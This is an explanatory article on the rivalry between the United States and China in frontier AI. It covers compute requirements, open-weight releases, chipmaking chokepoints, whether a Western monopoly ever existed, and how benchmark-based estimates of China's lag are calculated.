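# Competition between the United States and China over frontier AI, and the end of the Western monopoly

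## How advanced AI came to be led by American companies

Most companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are American or Chinese. Until about 2024, the best models came almost only from the United States. Chinese companies now release models of similar ability within months of American ones, often for anyone to download, although China has far less of the computing hardware that such models need. Both countries now treat the rivalry as a matter of trade policy and national security, and the arguments about it depend on a few technical facts about what these companies make and what they need to make it.

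### What a large AI model is

The large AI models discussed here are programs that continue text. A model takes in a passage as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line and carry out a task over many steps.

The model's computation uses an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. In the first, long phase, called pre-training, they run text through the model, compare its guess for each next token with the token that actually follows, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. In post-training, they refine the model using examples of good answers and rewards for success at tasks.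 A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence at a given date, so a model usually loses that status within a year.

Training takes a great deal of arithmetic. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish such figures for several of their largest models. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. Many recent models reduce this arithmetic with a "mixture of experts" design, in which a small routing component picks a few blocks of parameters for each token and leaves the rest idle. MiniMax M4, a Chinese model of December 2026, has about 2.74 trillion parameters but activates only about 66 billion at each step, as the Chinese news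 site 凤凰网 reported in *MiniMax M4上线* (2026).

Suppose a model like M4 trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 6 × 66 billion × 30 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. AI chips are processors built for this sort of calculation. A good one, Nvidia's H200, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One H200 would need about 940 years to train the model, and ten thousand would need about five weeks, not counting post-training and the experiments that come before the final run. This is why computing power, or compute, is important. A company's compute is the amount of calculation available to it, which depends on how many AI chips it has and how fast they are.

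Running a finished model takes only about two operations per active parameter per token, but all 2.74 trillion parameters have to sit in memory, including the inactive ones, because any of them may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, they would fill the memory of about 20 H200s. The chips must also read parameters from that memory repeatedly as they produce text, and if the memory is slow, the processor sits idle. Manufacturers therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which they stack in layers and place right beside the chip.

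Running a model is also a significant expense, even compared with training it. Agents use many tokens because they work through long tasks. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a product page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the average task in the company's test suite takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 with that model, Anthropic's best. Stanford HAI notes that running a model for a large user base can use more energy within months than training it did.

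A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the American non-profit Ai2, has 32 billion parameters, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has roughly 3 trillion. Stanford HAI found the two comparable on several tests and credits Ai2's careful selection and cleaning of training data for Olmo's performance.

### How models are compared and released

Comparisons of models rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October is a composite of several benchmarks and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and a general category of knowledge and reasoning. One of its coding tests measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change. Questions that circulate online can end up in training data, which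 lets a model score well from memory, so 60% of the index uses private questions or withheld answers.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped GPQA Diamond, a respected test of scientific reasoning, because the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Which of the top models ranks first can also depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the Intelligence Index, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 tasks from the eleven fields they consider most valuable, including chip design and finance, even though they rated it poor at software engineering.

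Companies release their models in different ways, and Lambert (2026) gives the usual definitions in *Open Language Models*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The developer of an open-source model, in the strict sense, also publishes the training data and code, so others can study or repeat the training. Few developers do this. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, developers released 80 without their training code. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it requests and pay by the token.

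The difference matters a good deal for politics because the owner of a closed model can raise the price, cut off a customer or block a use, whereas nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Very few people, however, own the 20 H200s needed to run that file. Chinese companies have the stronger reputation for openness, but a company's nationality does not determine whether it releases its weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max after releasing those of earlier flagships, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Two weeks later Amazon published the weights of a large model called Ergo.

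### Why the lead was American

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models that gives a rough measure of who built the field. Its staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list is not complete. By Stanford HAI's count of that list, Google produced 191 notable models between 2014 and 2025, Meta 86, OpenAI 59, Microsoft 42 and Nvidia 29. Alibaba, the most productive Chinese company, produced 25.

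Research talent was part of the reason. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and American universities and companies drew scientists from around the world, many of them from China. The United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, but Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. China leads in publications and citations, and its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Today's American lead in models is therefore hard to explain by research alone.

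Money explains more of the American lead. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI (The Next Web, 2026). These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China, so the ratio for total funding is smaller. But a company that needs ten thousand chips before it has anything to sell needs patient investors, and they were far easier to find in California, which received $218 billion of the American total.

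American companies also had data centres to house the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had spent years building them to rent out computing over the internet, so they already had the buildings, power contracts and engineers. Young laboratories could use these resources instead of building their own. Microsoft became OpenAI's main backer, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, although the count does not account for their size.

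Most of the chips in those data centres are Nvidia's. The Californian company made its name with video-game graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network requires the same kind of calculation, and Nvidia had also written software that let scientists use its processors for work other than graphics. By the end of 2025 its products supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supplied much of the rest, and the Chinese company Huawei supplied a small but growing share. The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

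Nvidia designs these chips but does not make them, and no American company could make them alone. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates virtually every leading AI chip in the world. It prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. The high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with the American firm Micron as the third large maker. Allies have therefore always supplied part of the hardware behind the American lead, and the chip controls that Washington later placed on China depend on that arrangement.

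### The main companies

In the United States, OpenAI develops the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, develops the Claude models. Google develops the Gemini models, chiefly through its research arm Google DeepMind. Meta, the owner of Facebook, popularised open weights with its LLaMA models from 2023 and now develops the Muse models.

The Chinese companies are less familiar abroad. DeepSeek is the best known because its R1 model shook stock markets worldwide by coming close to American models at lower cost (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, ABC News, 2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen series and reported that Qwen4-Max had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship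 AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and GLM-5.2 drew comparisons with the best of Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. MiniMax builds language models and video generators. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant and released a new version of its video model, Seedance 2.5, in July (Liu, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, is relevant mainly for its Ascend chips, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

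### Chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan with the goal of world leadership by 2030.
- October 2022: The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights.
- July 2026: Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it calls the world's largest open-weight model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026).
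- December 2026, United States: Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any public model in the comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*
- December 2026, China: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models in the same comparison.

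## What counts as a lead or a monopoly

With an American model first among all public models and a Chinese one first among those that anyone can download, either country can claim to lead in AI. The phrase can mean at least five things:

- having the most capable released model, one that customers can use or download;
- having the most capable model of any kind, including those that a company keeps to itself;
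- having the most computing power;
- having the widest adoption, which is the spread of AI into actual use;
- controlling inputs that others need and cannot get elsewhere, such as the machines that make AI chips.

The United States is ahead in released models and computing power. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the country would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outdo people at most intellectual work. But Chinese policymakers and companies put more of their effort into making models efficient and bringing AI into ordinary use.

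It is harder to say who is ahead on adoption. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models based on price and access, and thinks Washington is neglecting this contest while it concentrates on the frontier. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, that Chinese open-weight models were used more than American models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Yet businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. These last two claims are compatible, because OpenRouter's figures don't include businesses that buy directly from companies such as Anthropic or Google.

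Nobody outside the AI companies can rank their unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, expects a permanent split between commercial AI and classified AI whose abilities the public cannot see or measure. If that is right, public rankings will become less and less informative about where either country stands.

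Other writers divide the subject differently. Anthropic distinguishes four fronts: the capability of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races and give the United States a narrow lead in one. Anthropic treats compute as an essential input on every front, which would make it a cause of leadership rather than a kind of leadership. But Chinese companies have far less compute and still release models close to the best, so a country's rank in compute does not determine its rank in models, and it makes sense to assess the two separately.

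### What a monopoly requires

A lead is a matter of degree, but a monopoly in the strict sense requires a supplier to be the only source of something and to be able to exclude others from it. A company that refuses to serve a customer has no monopoly if the customer can buy the same thing from another supplier.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures how close a market is to having only one supplier. Economists calculate it by squaring each supplier's market share, adding up the squares and multiplying by 10,000. A sole supplier gives 10,000, two equal suppliers give 5,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Akimitsu puts the index for frontier model developers at about 500, so no company is close to a monopoly. On incomplete data for 2026, grouping the same developers by country raises the index to about 5,500, only slightly more than two equal countries would give.

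Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with each other, so they would act as a national monopoly only if the American government made them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes two attempts to do this. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Access to Fable abroad resumed on 1 July.

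According to legal commentators, the June order was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running model. By then, foreigners who lost access could turn to Chinese models that were only somewhat weaker. The US government had not shut foreigners out when American companies were the only suppliers. One can argue that it had an unused monopoly in those years, since the law behind the order dates from 2018. That is the closest the United States has come to a monopoly on released models.

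Every company trivially has a monopoly on its own unreleased models, since it can exclude everyone else from them, but it cannot know whether a rival has something as good. The West has never had a monopoly on computing power, because owning more chips does not stop others from owning some. Wide adoption does not exclude rivals either, because users can switch.

Control of inputs, by contrast, can be a monopoly in the full sense, with one supplier and effective exclusion, as it is for extreme-ultraviolet machines. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that ASML is their only supplier and that the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep them out of China, a policy that has held. TSMC comes close to a monopoly in advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory.

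China has its own near-monopoly in primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It produces about 99% of the world's supply, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

The power to exclude matters more here than the power to raise prices. If a metal makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only a thousandth, but cutting off the supply of the metal stops production of the chip. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies its rivals an input. A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that foreclosure is possible.

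### Whether "Western" means American

The United States does not have a monopoly on chipmaking by itself, so "Western" has to include the allies that make the machines, chips and memory. The House Select Committee on China writes that "the United States and its allies" control the chokepoints. But the allies have their own interests. China has been the largest market for chipmaking equipment for four years running, so the companies that sell it have a strong reason to resist tighter controls. The committee supports a bill, the MATCH Act, under which Washington would first ask its allies for matching restrictions and then close any remaining gaps by itself, partly through rules that extend American law to foreign-made goods.

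For frontier models, "Western" in practice means American. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China the "producer states" and everyone else, including allies, "dependent states". The June order supports their wording because at first it made no exception for allies. Most talk of a Western monopoly conflates the American lead in models with the allied hold on the machines and parts those models depend on.

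### Hard cases

Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how brief a monopoly on an AI ability can be. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from China's Z.ai could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected partners five months earlier, so its monopoly on this ability lasted at most five months. The monopoly was still valuable, because with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

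If rivals match each of a company's models after four or five months, the company can still stay in first place indefinitely by releasing better ones, but it will have each new ability to itself only briefly. A lead also begins before a model's release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before its partners did, so its lead in unreleased models may have been longer than the public dates suggest.

Price can also put a company ahead on one measure and behind on another. The economist Baker (2026) writes in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?* that the best Chinese models are somewhat weaker than the best American ones but often cost less than a tenth as much, and seem just as good for most tasks. Suppose people use such a model twice as much as its American rival and pay a tenth of the price per token. Its owner would lead in adoption but trail in capability, and would earn only a fifth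 of the rival's revenue, which would make it harder to pay for the next model out of sales.

Computing power is also hard to divide neatly between America and China. Alibaba has reportedly trained Qwen models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. An American company designed those chips and a Taiwanese one made them. A count of the chips on Chinese soil would exclude them, even though the models trained on them are Chinese by any ordinary standard.

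Some American AI products also depend on Chinese models. In March 2026, the makers of Cursor, an American program that helps developers write software, released a coding model called Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), they started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on a large body of mostly code, and then rewarded it for success at programming tasks. Cursor did not mention Kimi in the launch announcement and confirmed the connection after users spotted it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the Chinese base.

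Companies other than Cursor have also used Chinese models. The legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other models to train its own model, Inkling. Wu (2026) reported both cases in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

None of this gives China a chokepoint, at least for now. Moonshot cannot take back Kimi K2.5, but it could withhold a successor, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

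### The argument that the monopoly has ended

The claim that the monopoly is over can be set out in a few steps:

1. Only American companies could once build the most capable models.
2. Companies elsewhere can now build such models within months.
3. They can do so without American permission.
4. Therefore the American monopoly is gone.

The claim that only Americans could once build frontier AI is roughly true of the very best models but false of large models in general. Akimitsu's figures include 121 "frontier" models for 2023, a generous use of the word, and by that definition several countries were already producing them. Records of who released what, and when, are relevant to the claim, but they can't distinguish a company that was incapable from one that had the talent and chips but started late.

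Measured lags bear on whether others can now follow within months, but the answer depends on what "such models" means. If it means models at a fixed level, such as that of the best model of early 2024, Chinese companies passed that level long ago. If it means the best models of today, then nobody else has them during those months. Grogan, who defends a strong version of the argument, holds that training large models gives no durable advantage because the main techniques are public. That could be true even if American companies always had the newest abilities first. Accusations of distillation, or training on a rival's answers, also matter because a company that relies on copying can follow closely but still needs a rival ahead of it.

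The claim about permission is the most disputed, and the argument depends on it. If a patent owner licenses five factories, there are five suppliers, but most people would say the monopoly survives because the owner can still shut any of them down. The United States and its allies are in much the same position if Chinese companies build their models only because Washington lets the necessary chips and machines through.

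However, "without permission" can mean either that Chinese companies do not have to ask, or that they could carry on even if Washington and its allies refused them everything. The first was often true in April 2026, when American law did not require a licence for a Chinese company to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The second is much harder to show, but it is the meaning that matters for a monopoly, because Washington can close a gap in its law.

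The House Select Committee on China argues that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported chipmaking equipment, imported memory, American chips in foreign data centres and abilities taken from American models. Anthropic likewise says that loopholes in American export controls, distillation and Chinese talent have kept Chinese laboratories close. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, so its claim alone is weak evidence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives more weight to Chinese ingenuity. It argues that the controls raised costs and that Chinese companies responded with more efficient models, better software and chips that complied with the American rules. Washington, however, chose to allow the compliant chips.

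The best evidence on the other side is LongCat 2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan. It was among the three most used models on OpenRouter in June 2026, and Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. So a Chinese company can train a popular model without Nvidia. This doesn't show that it can do so without the allies, because Chinese-branded chips can contain foreign parts. In 2024 researchers found that Taiwan's TSMC had made a key component of Huawei's Ascend 910B, after a Chinese design firm ordered the component as if for its own products. Chinese chip factories also still depend heavily on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment.

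The question of permission applies only to future models, because neither Washington nor Beijing can recall the ones that Chinese companies have already published.

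## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from almost nothing to about eight months. Stanford HAI, using scores from March 2026, wrote that the gap in performance had "effectively closed". In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing centre, put the lag at about eight months. The estimates differ because the two organisations used different tests, and because Stanford HAI measured the gap in points while CAISI measured it in time.

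### How to calculate a lag

A lag is the time between the first model to reach a given level and a rival's first model to reach it. It is hard to calculate because models come out at intervals and rarely get identical scores. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 100 on some test in January and one that scores 110 in May, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 105 in September. There are three defensible ways to calculate the lag. It is four months if measured from May, when an American model first scored at least 105. It is eight if measured from January, when the best American model that the Chinese one beats came out. It is six if measured from March, when a straight line through the American scores passes 105.

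scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3, compared these methods on real scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when scaling01 counted from the American models just above and below it, and 6.1 months behind when scaling01 fitted lines to each country's scores. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same model was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind by the first method and 2.9 by the second. The choice of index therefore mattered more than the method. The July version of the Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The Epoch index also draws on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 was behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

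These lags all measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese one is now, so they do not depend on how good the newest American model is. If Anthropic released a vastly better model tomorrow, these backward-looking lags would not jump, although Chinese companies would have much further to go to catch up.

In July, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners. That date was probably too late. Claude Fable 5 is almost as capable as Mythos Preview by scaling01's own estimate, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, scores above Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. However, the forecast was for a different index, so Kimi's score does not conclusively refute it.

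### CAISI's method

CAISI borrows its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out from exam results how able each student is and how hard each question is. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

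p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

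Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimated them from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, choosing the values that best predicted which models had solved which tasks. It gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Among the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, this rule would give the only abstract reasoning test a fifth of the total weight and each of the three mathematics tests a fifteenth.

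To express the gap in ability as a time lag, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. A model counts as frontier here if it beats every earlier one from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

The method reduces each model's ability to one number. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, that number will fall somewhere in between, and the formula will predict too few successes in mathematics and too many in hacking. The Chinese models that CAISI has tested are uneven in this way.

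### The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On CAISI's scale, it scored about 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. The tripling is a rounded figure, and a later CAISI evaluation gives the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which would make the multiple about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about 93%. On a hard task, where DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is about 58%. The gap is much less visible on an easy task, where DeepSeek's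 chance is already 90% and GPT-5.5's is about 99%.

CAISI's scores show this pattern:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
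| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The factor of 12 is hard to see in these averages. On PortBench, for instance, scores of 78% and 44% imply odds of success that differ by a factor of only 4.5. This is because the factor of 12 applies to a single task of fixed difficulty. Most benchmarks also contain tasks that both models almost always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which bring their averages closer together.

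DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI put it eight months behind. The table is consistent with both estimates. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and trailed it by one point on the fifth. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

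According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called CAISI's evaluation "a hit piece" and objected in particular to the choice of held-out benchmarks, whose questions CAISI does not publish. The critics have a point, because outsiders cannot check whether PortBench is fair, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on China, so it is not neutral.

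However, keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models on them. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. The result does not depend on PortBench alone, because DeepSeek trailed by about as much on ARC-AGI-2, which an outside foundation wrote, and on the hacking puzzles, which are public, although CAISI estimated the hacking score from only part of the test.

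The weights given to each domain are easier to criticize than the secrecy, because someone who cares mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably weight those domains more heavily and would then find a much shorter lag.

Chinese models lose much of their price advantage when compared with equally weak American ones. Baker reports a price difference between models of unequal ability, whereas CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored 749 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

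### Later and earlier CAISI results

The newest overall result is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

At least part of China's apparent two-month gain on America between April and June could come from a change of tests. CAISI's July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek had done worst. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

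The six-month figure has some independent support. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used four benchmarks of long agentic tasks, none in CAISI's set, and also found that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

Small changes in how a test is set up can affect such scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how the model should lay out its answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

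The gap already varied by task before DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a late 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a school mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

### Public and private tests

The same split appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This difference largely explains why CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek than most others did.

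Even without leaked questions, developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble it and rewarding the model for solving them, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. The model then improves more on that kind of task than it does in general. American companies do this too, and Stanford HAI notes that Meta was accused of tuning Llama 4 for a leaderboard, which Meta disputed. The practice distorts a comparison between countries only if Chinese companies do it more or their models have less underlying general ability. The gap is wider on private tests, which suggests that one of these is true.

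Private tests may also be harder or contain more long tasks, and Chinese models may be weaker at those for reasons unrelated to practice. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write a private version of a public benchmark, with new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and see which models lose the most points.

Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 show how much a developer's choice of tests can affect how its model compares with rivals. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking or working with very long documents.

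### What Stanford's 2.7% means

Stanford HAI's claim that the gap has effectively closed is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the method that chess federations use to rate players. In March 2026, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference was 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

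This percentage has no real meaning, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Only differences between scores predict votes, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change none of Arena's predictions, but it would lower the percentage to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%.

On a chess-style scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the American model's 39-point lead multiplies them by 10^(39/400), or about 1.25. Users can therefore be expected to prefer the American model in about 56% of votes that produce a winner. This is a small advantage, and for someone who wants a pleasant answer to an ordinary question, the gap can fairly be called "effectively closed."

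The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap equals about five months. This rough conversion brings the most optimistic figure for China close to the others. A model can be five months behind and still lose only slightly more than half the votes, because users ask many questions that last year's models could already answer well.

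Stanford HAI itself has doubts about Arena, citing research suggesting that companies can gain from testing several private variants of a model and from training on Arena data. A high rank may therefore partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

News reports often give other percentages. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap had fallen from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. By October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at around 3%. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the test is, even when scores run from 0 to 100. On CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6% on GPQA Diamond and by 44% on PortBench. When both models approach the maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks whether or not the weaker one is catching up.

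### Open-weight models are not the same as Chinese models

Several of the best-known lag estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and writers often treat them as measures of China's lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better.

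The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and recalculated the index, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model can qualify even when it is probably still worse. If the rule instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI also says its figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

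Raschka counts differently and gets a shorter lag. When a company publishes a model's weights, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

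Raschka's figure of 64 days and Epoch AI's figure of four months could describe nearly the same situation. Raschka's is for the day of release, when the lag is shortest, while Epoch AI's is an average over all days. The lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. If a Chinese company released a model every four months, and each was two months behind on the day it came out, the lag would grow from two months to six before each new release and average four.

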